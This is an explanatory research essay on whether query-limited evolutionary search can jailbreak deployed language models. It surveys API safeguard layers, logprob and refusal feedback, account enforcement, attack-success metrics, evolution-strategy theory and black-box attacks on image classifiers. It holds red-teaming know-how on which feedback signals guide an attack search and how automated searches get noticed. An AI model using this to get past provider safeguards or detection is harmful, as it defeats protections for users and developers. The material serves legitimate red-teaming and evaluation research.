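# Can evolutionary search with a limited number of queries find jailbreaks of deployed language models?

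## Jailbreaks, API access and query budgets

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, which take in text and write text back, and which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, and users have looked for ways around the refusals ever since. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". It does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, because it publishes them anyway.

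Red-teaming means attacking one's own or a client's system, with permission, to find its failures. A red-teamer and a criminal may send the same text, and the model cannot reliably tell who has permission. Anthropic faces a similar problem with penetration testing, which security professionals do every day. It expects its model Claude Fable 5 to block this work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. A red-teamer on an ordinary account can expect to face the same obstacles as an attacker.

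### The layers of a deployed system

Customers who use a language model over the internet rarely interact with the model alone. The developer has adjusted the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it declines certain requests in its own words. Separate models, called safeguard classifiers, read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. The provider also decides who may use which model, reviews the logs afterwards, and can restrict or close the account of a customer who keeps sending harmful requests.

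The classifiers differ considerably between companies. Anthropic gives Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models, which means they deliberately block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A block is therefore poor evidence that the input was dangerous. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, which also covers the older GPT-5.6 models, describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that run while a GPT-5.6 model is writing and may delay the output for several seconds. The adjustable filters in Google's *Safety settings* are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, although some built-in protections, such as those against content that endangers children, always stay on. An attack on Gemini with default settings may therefore be up against quite different safeguards from an attack on Claude.

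Account enforcement can draw on a longer history than a classifier that reads one exchange, because a reviewer can look at a thousand exchanges in the logs. An automated search may send hundreds of inputs that differ from each other by only a word or two, almost all of them failures, which makes it conspicuous there. OpenAI asks developers whose applications serve individual people to attach a stable, privacy-preserving identifier to each request. A provider can then trace such a search to one user without penalizing the application's other users.

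### What a searcher learns from one query

An API (application programming interface) lets programs send inputs to a model and read its outputs. A searcher with only API access cannot see the model's weights, gradients or internal scores. How quickly a search can improve an input depends heavily on how much information each attempt returns.

The most informative response to a query would be a gradient, which shows how a small change to each component of the input would push the output. A single query can therefore guide changes to the entire input. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so anyone can get gradients from an open-weight model they download, but not through the commercial APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

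An image classifier typically produces a class score for each label it knows, such as 0.71 for "cat" and 0.12 for "fox". A searcher who alters a few pixels and sees the "cat" score drop to 0.69 knows that the change helped, even though the label is still "cat". Derivative-free optimisation needs only these measured scores to improve a candidate.

A language model doesn't output a score for how close it is to refusing. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the closest equivalent on a current commercial API, the safety scores for Gemini on Google Cloud. When the adjustable filters are on, the API returns a probability score and a severity score for each of four categories of harm, even if the filter has removed the response. In Google's sample of a blocked answer, the "dangerous content" category has a probability of 0.954 and a severity of 0.434. These scores rate the text, not how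 close the model was to refusing. When the filters are off, which is the default, the API returns no scores.

Token probabilities are the next level of access below class scores. A language model generates text in tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the length of a short word. Before generating each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, usually called "logprobs". A searcher can use them to see a refusal become less likely while the model is still refusing.

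Logprobs have become harder to get. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) introduced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, giving probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. By August 2026, newer Gemini models lacked them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told it was intended for the 3.X models. Anthropic's endpoint for requests written for OpenAI's software ignores any request for logprobs and leaves the field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

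OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* still lists logprobs as an optional output, but the GPT-6 models return them only when reasoning (the working-out that a model does before it answers) is switched off. OpenAI allows that setting on the cheaper GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Support was already inconsistent in earlier models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs without trouble, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave server errors when asked for two or more candidate tokens at each position.

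For the more capable models, a searcher mostly has to work from the full text of the answer, which is less exact than a probability but still useful. A model may refuse flatly, offer something milder, or answer half the question, and a careful reader could rank these responses. But a search can't compare them until something converts that judgment into a score.

The least informative reply is one-bit feedback, from which the searcher learns only whether the attempt was blocked. The searcher can't distinguish an attempt that almost got through from one that wasn't close.

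Current APIs return a little more than this. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops Claude, the caller receives a refusal marker, a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so the caller can tell which layer acted. These classifiers run while the answer is streaming, so part of it may already have reached the caller. Google returns an error with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" and none of the blocked content. None of this measures how close the attempt came to succeeding, which would be the most useful information for a search. Someone using another company's product built on one of these APIs sees only what that company passes on, which may be just an apology.

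### Query budgets

A query budget is the maximum number of inputs the searcher may send to the target, so a conversation in which the searcher sends ten messages uses ten queries. Red-teamers may also measure their budgets in tokens or money, and there is no fixed conversion between queries, tokens and money.

At hypothetical prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, 1,000 queries of 500 tokens each cost $2.50 for input. Replies of 300 tokens each add $7.50, for a total of $10. If the model reasons at length and produces 3,000 billable tokens per reply, the total rises to $77.50. Full answers are longer than refusals, so each query tends to cost more as a search begins to succeed.

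The price of a query can also depend on which part of the prompt the search changes. OpenAI caches the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins the same way, so a search that changes only the end of a long prompt can get a discount that it would mostly lose by changing the first few words.

Queries are probably the fairest unit for comparing two search methods, because prices change and models differ in how much text they produce. A red team planning its work needs to know the cost in money, including the cost of any model that writes the attacks or grades the answers. If the provider closes an account after 200 suspicious requests, an attacker may be limited by that number rather than by total queries or money.

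### The judge and the attack success rate

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer was harmful. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in three steps: an attacker turns a harmful request into an input, the target model responds, and the judge returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure. The judge compares the response with the original request, not the altered input. This is sensible because a model that misreads a garbled prompt and answers a harmless question hasn't provided the harmful content the attacker wanted.

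The longer a search runs, the more likely the judge is to mark a harmless answer as harmful at least once. If a judge makes this mistake on one harmless answer in 1,000, and the target never gives a harmful answer, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts at a single request is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A success that appears only once in a long run should be checked again, preferably by a different judge.

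The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate (ASR). ASR@N is the share of harmful requests that the model answers at least once in N attempts. Suppose a test makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 35 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of the requests. ASR@10 is then 20%, but the estimate of ASR@1 is only 3.5%, the share of all attempts that succeeded. A reader who sees "attack success rate" without the N cannot tell which figure is meant.

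The choice of N, the number of attempts, can change which attack looks better. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Randomly altering the text of a request did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate method, but had overtaken it by N = 15. Comparing attacks at large N would address this problem, but it is often too expensive to do directly.

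Feng and colleagues treat the N attempts as independent, so it makes no difference whether they run one after another or all at once. This assumption suits Best-of-N, which makes N independent attempts at a request and counts a success if any one works, but not a search that builds each attempt on the results of earlier ones. For such a search, ASR@N still measures whether anything worked within N attempts, but formulas that rely on independence no longer apply.

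### What "can find" may mean

The question is whether an evolutionary search with API-only access and a limited query budget can find jailbreaks of deployed language models. The search of most interest is the (1+1) evolution strategy, which repeatedly makes a small random change to a single candidate input and keeps the change unless the score falls. The question is ambiguous mostly because "can find" is ambiguous.

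Finding a jailbreak may mean obtaining one harmful answer. This is the least demanding sense, and ASR@N measures it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an input that worked once may not work again. If a search succeeds on its 400th query and the winning input then works twice in 100 repeats, the searcher has a harmful answer, but the input is too unreliable to be much use as an attack.

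In a stricter sense, finding a jailbreak means finding a fixed input for one request that keeps producing the harmful content when someone resends it. Measuring that reliability takes fresh queries after the search ends, and these should also count toward the query budget.

The most demanding sense of "jailbreak" is a universal jailbreak, one attack that works across many harmful requests. Breadth is one of four axes in Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and a technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero on it. The other axes are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If a cheap automatic search reliably found a jailbreak, that jailbreak should score high on the last axis, even if nobody had published the technique.

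A real jailbreak can still rate low on the same scale. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same behaviour rates as only informational, because every scanner detects it.

The target can be either the trained model alone or the guarded system, which includes classifiers and account enforcement. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on a private machine is attacking the model alone, with no classifier to block inputs and no account to lose. These two targets and the three senses of "can find" make six questions, which don't all have the same answer. For instance, a high ASR@N against a bare model doesn't show whether the successful inputs would work again, carry over to another request, or get past a classifier.

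## How a (1+1) evolution strategy searches, and what sparse mutations change

The "1+1" in "(1+1) evolution strategy" stands for one parent (the current candidate) and one child (a randomly changed copy of the parent). Each step uses one query, because the parent's score is already known.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel devised the method in the 1960s, as students at the Technical University of Berlin, to run physical experiments rather than computer programs. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes two rules: change all the variables at once, mostly by small random amounts, and go back to the old settings if the result is worse. In its decisive test in June 1964, on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow, the method outperformed both one that adjusted a single variable at a time and one that estimated gradients.

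### Real-valued candidates and the one-fifth rule

Suppose the candidate is a list of d real numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and a lower score is better. Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth*, give the usual modern form of the algorithm:

1. Draw a random number from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for each of the d variables. Multiply all of them by a step size σ and add them to the parent to make the child.
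2. Measure the child's score.
3. If the child is at least as good as the parent, make it the new parent and increase σ by a fixed factor.
4. Otherwise keep the parent and reduce σ by a smaller factor.

Under the one-fifth success rule, σ holds steady when one child in five succeeds. If a success multiplies σ by 1.5, a failure usually divides it by the fourth root of 1.5, about 1.107, so four failures cancel one success.

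The rule is a compromise between steps that are too small and steps that are too large. On a smooth function, nearly half of all tiny steps succeed, but each gains almost nothing. Very large steps would gain a lot but almost never succeed. Rechenberg calculated the best success rate for two artificial functions, getting about 0.27 for the "sphere", where the score depends only on the distance to the best point, and about 0.184 for a "corridor", a straight slope between walls. He proposed 0.2 for general use.

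The step size has to keep shrinking as the candidate improves. Beyer and Schwefel show a run on a 10-variable sphere function, with the step size σ fixed at 1, that improves quickly for a while and then almost stops. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (Glasmachers, 2017) points out that such an algorithm without step-size adaptation can be as slow as pure random search.

Adaptation can also fail. If even tiny steps succeed less than a fifth of the time, for example at a sharp ridge, σ keeps shrinking and the search stalls far from the best point. On a plateau, every child ties with its parent and ties count as successes, so σ grows until the children are random jumps. Counting ties as failures would be no better, because σ would shrink towards zero. Glasmachers excludes plateaus from the convergence proof.

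The algorithm uses scores only to decide which of two candidates is better. If the parent scores 0.71 for "cat", children scoring 0.69 and 0.10 both count as successes, although the second is far more useful to an attacker. Ignoring the size of the improvement wastes information, but it also makes the method robust to changes in how the score is scaled. A probability and its logarithm rank candidates in the same order, so they produce the same search.

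### How the cost grows with the number of variables

Arnold and Beyer's *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* gives the distribution of the gain in one step on the sphere for large d, and the best possible speed follows from it. Let R be the distance to the best point and s = σd/R the step size relative to R. The fall in squared distance, multiplied by d/(2R²), is normally distributed with mean −s²/2 and standard deviation s. The mean is negative because most random steps lead away from the best point.

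Selection discards negative gains, so the average gain per step is s·φ(s/2) − (s²/2)·Φ(−s/2), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The maximum is 0.202, at s ≈ 1.22, where 27% of children succeed, in agreement with Rechenberg's figure. At this s, each step multiplies the distance by about exp(−0.202/d), so halving the distance takes (ln 2/0.202)·d, or about 3.4d, evaluations.

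| Variables (d) | Evaluations to halve the distance | Distance left after 1,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 342 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3,420 | 82% |
| 150,528 | about 515,000 | 99.87% |

The last row is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel. By this measure, an attacker with 1,000 queries would make almost no progress, which is one reason to change whole tiles of an image together. But the measure slightly overstates the difficulty, since an attacker only has to move the image across the boundary to another label and doesn't need to find the best point.

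In other respects the table is optimistic, because it assumes a perfect step size throughout. In experiments with up to 10,000 variables, Morinaga and colleagues measured rates of at most about 0.1/d, which doubles the number of evaluations per halving to roughly 7d. They also proved that on a broad class of smooth, bowl-shaped functions the algorithm cannot converge faster than exp(−1/d) per step in the long run. Better tuning can therefore improve the constant, but the number of evaluations will still grow in proportion to d.

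Most functions curve more sharply in some directions than in others. The eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, measure the curvature in each principal direction. Let L be the smallest eigenvalue and Tr(H) the sum of all the eigenvalues. Morinaga and Sakuma (2021), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation*, proved that on quadratic bowls the error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c·L/Tr(H)) per step, for some constant c. If all d directions curve equally, L/Tr(H) is 1/d.

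If one of 100 variables has 100 times the curvature of the others, L/Tr(H) is 1/199, about half the sphere's 1/100. If 50 variables are that steep, it falls to 1/5,050. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, the usual measure of difficulty, is 100 in both cases. So a few steep variables do little harm, but many can slow the search about fiftyfold.

Having only a few important variables can even make the search much faster if the rest don't matter at all. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 variables affect the score. L is then zero, so the theorem no longer applies, but random changes to the other 980 variables have no effect and the search behaves exactly as if it had 20 variables. Halving the distance takes around 70 evaluations instead of 3,420, and the searcher doesn't need to know which 20 variables matter.

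### Discrete candidates

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a search over text keeps its steps small by changing only a few components at a time. The standard version changes each of a string's n components independently with probability 1/n. This is a sparse mutation, with one change per child on average. With n = 100, about 37% of children have exactly one change, 26% have more, and 37% are exact copies of the parent. When queries are limited, it is better not to send the copies.

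Schwefel ran into the difficulty with discrete steps in a 1965 diploma thesis. On a simple two-variable problem, the search got stuck at points where all the nearest neighbours were worse and only a larger jump would have helped, but the mutations almost never made one. This led to the switch to continuous variables and Gaussian mutations, a switch that isn't possible when searching over words.

A discrete search can still adjust its mutation rate, the probability that each component changes. *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates with Provably Optimal Success Rules* (Doerr, Doerr and Lengler, 2019) treats the one-fifth rule as one of a family of rules for doing this, each with its own update strength and target success rate. But the smallest possible change is still one whole component, so lowering the rate won't help if every one-component change makes the candidate worse.

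In OneMax, the standard example of an easy discrete problem, the score is the number of bits in which a candidate matches a hidden string of n bits. Suppose k bits are still wrong. The chance that a mutation corrects one particular wrong bit and leaves the others alone is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Correcting any one of the k wrong bits raises the score, so a step improves it with probability at least k/(en), and the average wait for an improvement is at most en/k steps.

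Adding up these waits as k falls to 1 gives roughly en ln n evaluations, or 1,250 for n = 100. A random start has about 50 bits right, and the exact sum from there is 1,220. Both figures are tiny compared with the 2^100 possible strings.

Going from 50 wrong bits to 10 takes about 430 evaluations, and correcting the last 10 takes about 800, so an attack that needs only 90 of the 100 bits to be right can stop after about a third of the full run. But bits are the easiest case. If each component has r possible values and only one is right, the bound grows by a factor of r − 1, and r can be in the tens of thousands for a language model's tokens.

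### When selection has nothing to act on

If the hidden string stays the same but the score is 1 for the complete string and 0 for anything else, a candidate with 99 bits right scores the same as one with none. Until the search finds the string, every child ties with its parent and is accepted, so the search moves at random.

A cleverer method would not do better. Until the search hits the target, every query returns zero, so the results don't favor any untried string over another. If every string is equally likely to be the target, T queries find it with probability at most T/2^n. For n = 100 and T = 1,250, which is enough queries to solve OneMax, this bound is about 1 in 10^27.

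This example is hopeless because there is only one target. If one candidate in 500 worked, random guessing would find a success in 500 attempts on average, even on a plateau. A successful attack on a system that returns only "blocked" or "not blocked" is therefore not evidence that selection helped, because successes may have been common enough to find by chance.

In intermediate cases, the score guides the search only part of the way. Suppose two particular bits out of 100 must change together, because changing either one alone lowers the score. The standard mutation flips exactly those two bits about once in 27,000 attempts. If three bits must change together, it does so about once in 2.7 million. A search can improve the score for hundreds of steps and then use up the rest of its budget trying to make such a change.

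Selection is therefore worthwhile only if small changes often bring partial progress and the searcher can measure it. The measurement also has to track the searcher's actual goal. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to look for spacecraft controllers with a mathematical certificate of safe docking. When the search ranked designs by simulated performance alone, none of the 10,120 new designs passed the certificate check. When it kept the same ranking but reserved half the surviving places for certified designs, 515 passed. Simulated performance was a poor guide to certification, and checking afterwards couldn't make up for that.

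### How much one comparison reveals

A comparison between a new candidate and the best one so far has two outcomes, so it yields at most one bit of information. More generally, a comparison with k outcomes yields at most log2(k) bits. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) use this limit in *Tuning without Peeking*. Their method, BBoxER, adjusts a language model through an evolutionary search that receives only comparison results from the training data. For a given random seed, b two-way comparisons can therefore lead to at most 2^b different final models.

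The same count gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons an attack needs. A search needs at least 100 two-way comparisons to pick out any one of 2^100 strings. The evolution strategy needs about 1,220 on OneMax because most of its comparisons yield much less than one bit of information.

The searcher learns very little from an outcome that is nearly certain in advance. If a child succeeds with probability p, comparing it with its parent yields −p log2(p) − (1−p) log2(1−p) bits of information on average. This is 0.72 bits at the one-fifth rule's target rate. On a 100-bit OneMax problem with one bit still wrong, about one child in 272 improves, and the average falls to 0.035 bits. For the single hidden target, the average is practically zero.

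One comparison may also require many queries. BBoxER compares models on a whole dataset, and someone looking for a universal jailbreak would similarly have to try each candidate on many harmful requests. With 50 requests per candidate, a budget of 1,000 queries allows 20 evaluations, so comparisons between a child and its parent provide at most 20 bits.

A search that takes in little information cannot overfit much, which is the main point of BBoxER. Labiad and colleagues derive a formula for how many comparisons a search can make before its measured score becomes unreliable. With 1,000 independent test cases, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the final score is within 10 percentage points of the true one after up to 23 two-way comparisons. This is a worst-case bound, so real searches may stay reliable for longer. But a prompt that won hundreds of comparisons on a few dozen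 requests still needs to be tested on requests the search did not use.

Noise makes comparisons even less informative. Because a language model's answers vary, the same input can score 7 once and 5 the next time. If the search records the 7, it will reject a child that reliably scores 6. Arnold and Beyer analysed this effect on the sphere function and found that a parent whose score is never measured again tends to be overvalued, which leads to fewer successes and long periods of stagnation. The one-fifth rule can then become useless, because it shrinks the steps when successes are rare, even if the cause is an overvalued parent.

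One remedy is to measure the parent again at every step, but this doubles the number of queries. Arnold and Beyer found that it also reduces the expected gain per step, because an inflated parent score makes the search reject many children that look better only by luck. Another remedy is to average several measurements of each candidate, but halving the noise takes four measurements.

### Sparse, dense and heavy-tailed mutations

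Rechenberg and Schwefel's original rule used dense mutations, which change every variable a little. On the sphere, a sparse mutation does nearly as well. If all d variables are equally far from their best values and each mutation changes one at random by a Gaussian step of the best size, the same kind of calculation as before gives a rate of about 0.16/d, compared with 0.202/d for dense steps. Halving the distance takes 4.3d evaluations instead of 3.4d.

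The gap is much wider when few variables matter. In the example with 20 important variables out of 1,000, every dense mutation changes all 20. A mutation of one random variable changes an important one only 2% of the time, so 98% of queries test changes that do nothing. Sparse mutation also does badly when variables have to move together, as in a narrow diagonal valley, where any sizeable change to one variable alone makes the score worse.

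Sparse mutation usually works better in discrete problems, because a change to many positions can't also be small. Suppose one bit in a long string is still wrong and each of the n bits flips with probability c/n. The chance of correcting that bit and changing nothing else is about c·e^(−c)/n, which is highest at c = 1, an average of one flip per child. With an average of three flips, the expected wait is about 2.5 times as long as with one. With ten, it is about 800 times as long, since almost every child that corrects the last error introduces new ones.

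The sparsest mutation changes exactly one random component each time. On OneMax with 100 bits, this takes about 450 evaluations from a random start, compared with 1,220 for the standard mutation, partly because it never produces a copy of the parent. But it can't make an improvement that requires two simultaneous changes when each change alone lowers the score. The standard mutation occasionally changes two or three components at once, so it can still find such improvements.

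Heavy-tailed mutations are mostly small but occasionally very large. The usual real-valued example is the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian. *Abnormal Mutations* (de Nobel, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) tested six mutation distributions in the (1+1) strategy and found only small differences on the sphere function. The Cauchy version was the slowest, and it fell further behind as the number of variables rose from 2 to 50. The paper also cites earlier work in which Cauchy mutations did better on functions with many local optima, where a long jump can free a stuck search.

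Cauchy steps are also close to sparse, because one component is often much larger than all the others. To test whether this mattered, de Nobel and colleagues rescaled every mutation to the same length so that only the directions differed. The differences in speed disappeared, so on the sphere, at least, the slowdown came from the lengths of the steps, not their directions. However, the sphere looks the same from every direction, so we can infer little from this result about problems in which particular variables have to change together.

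### More elaborate methods at small budgets

The (1+1) strategy stores one candidate and one step size. Its best-known extension, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), produces several children per generation and uses the successful ones to estimate which variables should change together. It stores these estimates in a covariance matrix, which has d(d+1)/2 separate entries for d variables. That is 465 entries for 30 variables and 5,050 for 100.

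Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, considers about 1,000 evaluations too few to estimate this matrix well with 30 or more variables. CMA-ES still did well in Ambrosini's tests. After 15 minutes on the design of an 85-variable concrete shell, CMA-ES and a hybrid version of it had both reached values 48% lower (better) than the best result from the optimizers in four existing design tools. Differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between old ones, did better on a 22-variable building problem that included yes-or-no choices. This result is relevant to text because every choice in text is discrete.

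Model-based methods fit a statistical model to the scores so far and use it to choose the next query. Ambrosini notes that they work well when each evaluation uses a lot of resources and there are few variables, but that their computing time grows quickly with the number of variables. Computing time may not matter when queries are the scarce resource, but the data needed to fit the model are a more serious problem. A full quadratic model has 496 coefficients for 30 variables and 5,151 for 100. Simpler models need fewer queries but can miss interactions between variables.

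In October 2026, Jain and colleagues reported a direct test of how the budget affects the comparison. They ran CMA-ES and a search with plain Gaussian mutation from the same ten random seeds at three budgets on a second spacecraft problem, pursuit of a manoeuvring target. The score is the radius within which the controller is guaranteed to capture the target.

| Proposals allowed | Gaussian mutation, median radius | CMA-ES, median radius | Seeds on which CMA-ES won |
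|---|---|---|---|
| 534 | 0.0404 | 0.0458 | 4 of 10 |
| 1,062 | 0.0386 | 0.0342 | 10 of 10 |
| 2,118 | 0.0385 | 0.0294 | 10 of 10 |

At the original allowance of 534 proposals, the two methods performed similarly, and the small difference could easily be chance. At two and four times that allowance, CMA-ES did better on every seed. The results at 534 proposals alone would have given no reason to choose CMA-ES for a longer run.

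The Gaussian search, however, kept a population, so it was not a (1+1) strategy. It also used some knowledge of control theory and shrank its steps on a fixed schedule, to about two millionths in the longest run. That schedule may be why it stopped improving, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. A (1+1) strategy with the one-fifth rule would have adjusted its step size based on its results, and might have kept improving.

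CMA-ES doesn't always need a long run to beat Gaussian mutation. On a third problem, with 15 variables and only 120 proposals, it won on 17 of 20 seeds. It did much worse on the docking problem. Its first steps were so large that nearly every child failed certification, which left the search on a plateau, and the median run stopped after 56 of the 534 proposals. Restarting with the same step size didn't help. With steps a hundredth of the size and a different restart scheme, CMA-ES used all 534 proposals and beat Gaussian mutation on 18 of 20 seeds. However, Jain and colleagues had tried several step sizes and reported the best.

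## What the search achieved against image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still recognises what it shows. In the usual version of the problem, the image is a list of d brightness values between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each by at most a small amount ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's top label is wrong. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

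### Tiling and Cauchy mutations

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, used evolution strategies to attack Inception v3, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The attack needed only the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

They posed the problem in two ways. The continuous version allows each component of the perturbation to take any value between −ε and ε. The corner-only version allows only −ε or ε, so each component is a binary choice, much as in OneMax. This restriction does little to weaken the attack, because successful perturbations usually have nearly every component at one extreme or the other, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observed in *Square Attack*.

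An Inception v3 input has d = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 components. On the sphere function, a (1+1) strategy needs about 3.4d evaluations to halve its distance to the best point. At that rate, halving the distance here would take roughly 920,000 queries, far more than the limit of 10,000.

Tiling makes d smaller by dividing the image into a grid of squares and giving all the pixels in a square the same change. Meunier and colleagues count tiles along one side of the image, so n tiles means n² squares. The paper doesn't specify whether each tile has a separate value for each colour channel. If it does, a grid with 50 tiles per side leaves 7,500 variables, about 36 times fewer than before, and one with 30 leaves 2,700, about 99 times fewer. If one value covers all three channels, both reductions are three times as large.

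These are the main untargeted results on Inception v3. Some of the figures for the two CMA methods come from a comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues at ε = 0.05 (about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file).

| Optimiser | Success | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1), one tiling | 95.2% | 60 | – |
| Cauchy (1+1), another tiling | 97.3% | 63 | – |
| CMA-ES, continuous | 99.2% | 259 | 630 |
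| Diagonal CMA, corner-only | 97.7% | 20 | 424 |

Diagonal CMA is a variant of CMA-ES that needs less computation. It adapts a separate step size for each variable but ignores how variables interact. CMA-ES had the highest success rate of the four, but the Cauchy (1+1) strategy needed less than a quarter as many queries on a typical image. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because researchers normally count queries only for successful attacks, which makes a method that fails on the hardest images appear to need fewer queries. In an appendix, a different loss function (the score that the search minimizes) gave a success rate of 99.4%, slightly above the earlier 99.2%, with an average of 491 queries.

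The two baselines were random search, which succeeded on about 38% of images, and a (1+1) strategy with Gaussian mutations, which succeeded on 88% to 93%. Most of the gain therefore came from selection, and Cauchy mutations added a few points. Cauchy mutations may help because a very long step overshoots the limit on ε and, after clipping, lands on a corner, where the successful perturbations tend to be. De Nobel and colleagues found that Cauchy runs were slower on the sphere function, but that function has no such limit, so the results do not conflict.

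Meunier and colleagues also found that a single random tiled pattern, with no search, is often enough to change the label. This helps explain the low medians, because for many images the search started close to the decision boundary. A search that ends after 60 evaluations has done very little optimising. Even with 2,700 variables, halving the distance to the optimum of the sphere function would take around 9,300 evaluations.

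Targeted attacks can't rely on this as much. The paper's best targeted result was 100% success with an average of 6,662 queries, under a limit of 100,000. That average is more than ten times the average for the untargeted result with 99.2% success.

### Squares that can go anywhere

Andriushchenko and colleagues dropped the fixed grid. Their Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at an extreme value. At every step it chooses a square at a random position, sets each colour channel within it to one extreme, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. This is effectively a (1+1) search, though they call it random search.

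The step size follows a fixed schedule instead of the one-fifth rule. Each square initially covers 5% of the image, or about 67 by 67 pixels on Inception v3. The attack halves this area eight times over 10,000 queries, so the final squares are about four pixels wide.

On Inception v3, the attack failed on 0.3% of images and took 197 queries on average, while CMA-ES with tiling failed on 0.8% and took 630. A simple search with well-chosen mutations therefore beat a much more complex optimiser. On another classifier, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

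A further experiment, on the classifier ResNet-50, measured how the shape of the mutation affects the number of queries needed. When each step changed scattered pixels independently, the attack took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel a single value throughout the square reduced it to 73. All three versions succeeded on every image, so the attack did not need grouped pixels to defeat this classifier.

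### Changing only a few pixels

Some attacks limit the number of altered pixels instead of the size of each change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, which first appeared in 2020, proposed a search for this problem that uses sparse mutations throughout:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each an extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1.
2. Swap some of them for pixels outside the set, and give the new ones random extreme colours.
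3. Query the classifier and keep the swap only if the loss falls.
4. Repeat, with smaller swaps as the search goes on.

A tie counts as a failure here, so on a plateau Sparse-RS stays where it is.

With k = 150 pixels, or 0.3% of a 224-by-224 image, the search fooled VGG-16 on every image, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. When the search was limited to 50 pixels, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of the attacked images, including the few it would have misclassified anyway. The best competing attack with full access to the model's gradients reached 87.0%. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so they are less useful for deciding which 50 pixels to replace outright.

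Croce and colleagues explain the low query counts with a simplified model in which each component has a fixed effect on the score. Suppose the search swaps one component at a time and needs k components that all rank among the m most useful of d. When it has i such components, a random swap removes a useless component with probability (k − i)/k and brings in a new useful one with probability (m − i)/(d − k). The waiting times, added up as for OneMax, total less than (d − k)·k·(ln k + 2)/(m − k).

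For d = 50,000 and k = 50, the bound is about 33,000 queries if the components must come from the best 500, but about 3,000 if they can come from the best 5,000. The search needs few queries when many solutions are adequate.

Confining the changes to one place makes the problem harder. The patch version of Sparse-RS, using a single 20-by-20 patch that covers 0.8% of the image, succeeded on 87.8% of images against VGG-16. It averaged 2,160 queries, counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the limit. A targeted attack with a 40-by-40 patch succeeded on 72.7% of images and averaged 22,912 queries.

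Croce and colleagues also searched for universal patches, meant to push any image towards a chosen label. The search scored each candidate on 30 images and replaced those images every 10,000 queries to avoid overfitting. After 100,000 queries, the 50-by-50 patches from two versions of the search worked about 71% and 73% of the time. These reusable patches needed a query budget hundreds of times larger than the average of 171 queries it took to fool VGG-16 on a single image.

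### Stronger classifiers and newer attacks

The classifiers in these experiments had no defences. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. In 2019, an attack by Meunier and colleagues succeeded only 30% to 40% of the time against an adversarially trained classifier for 32-by-32 images.

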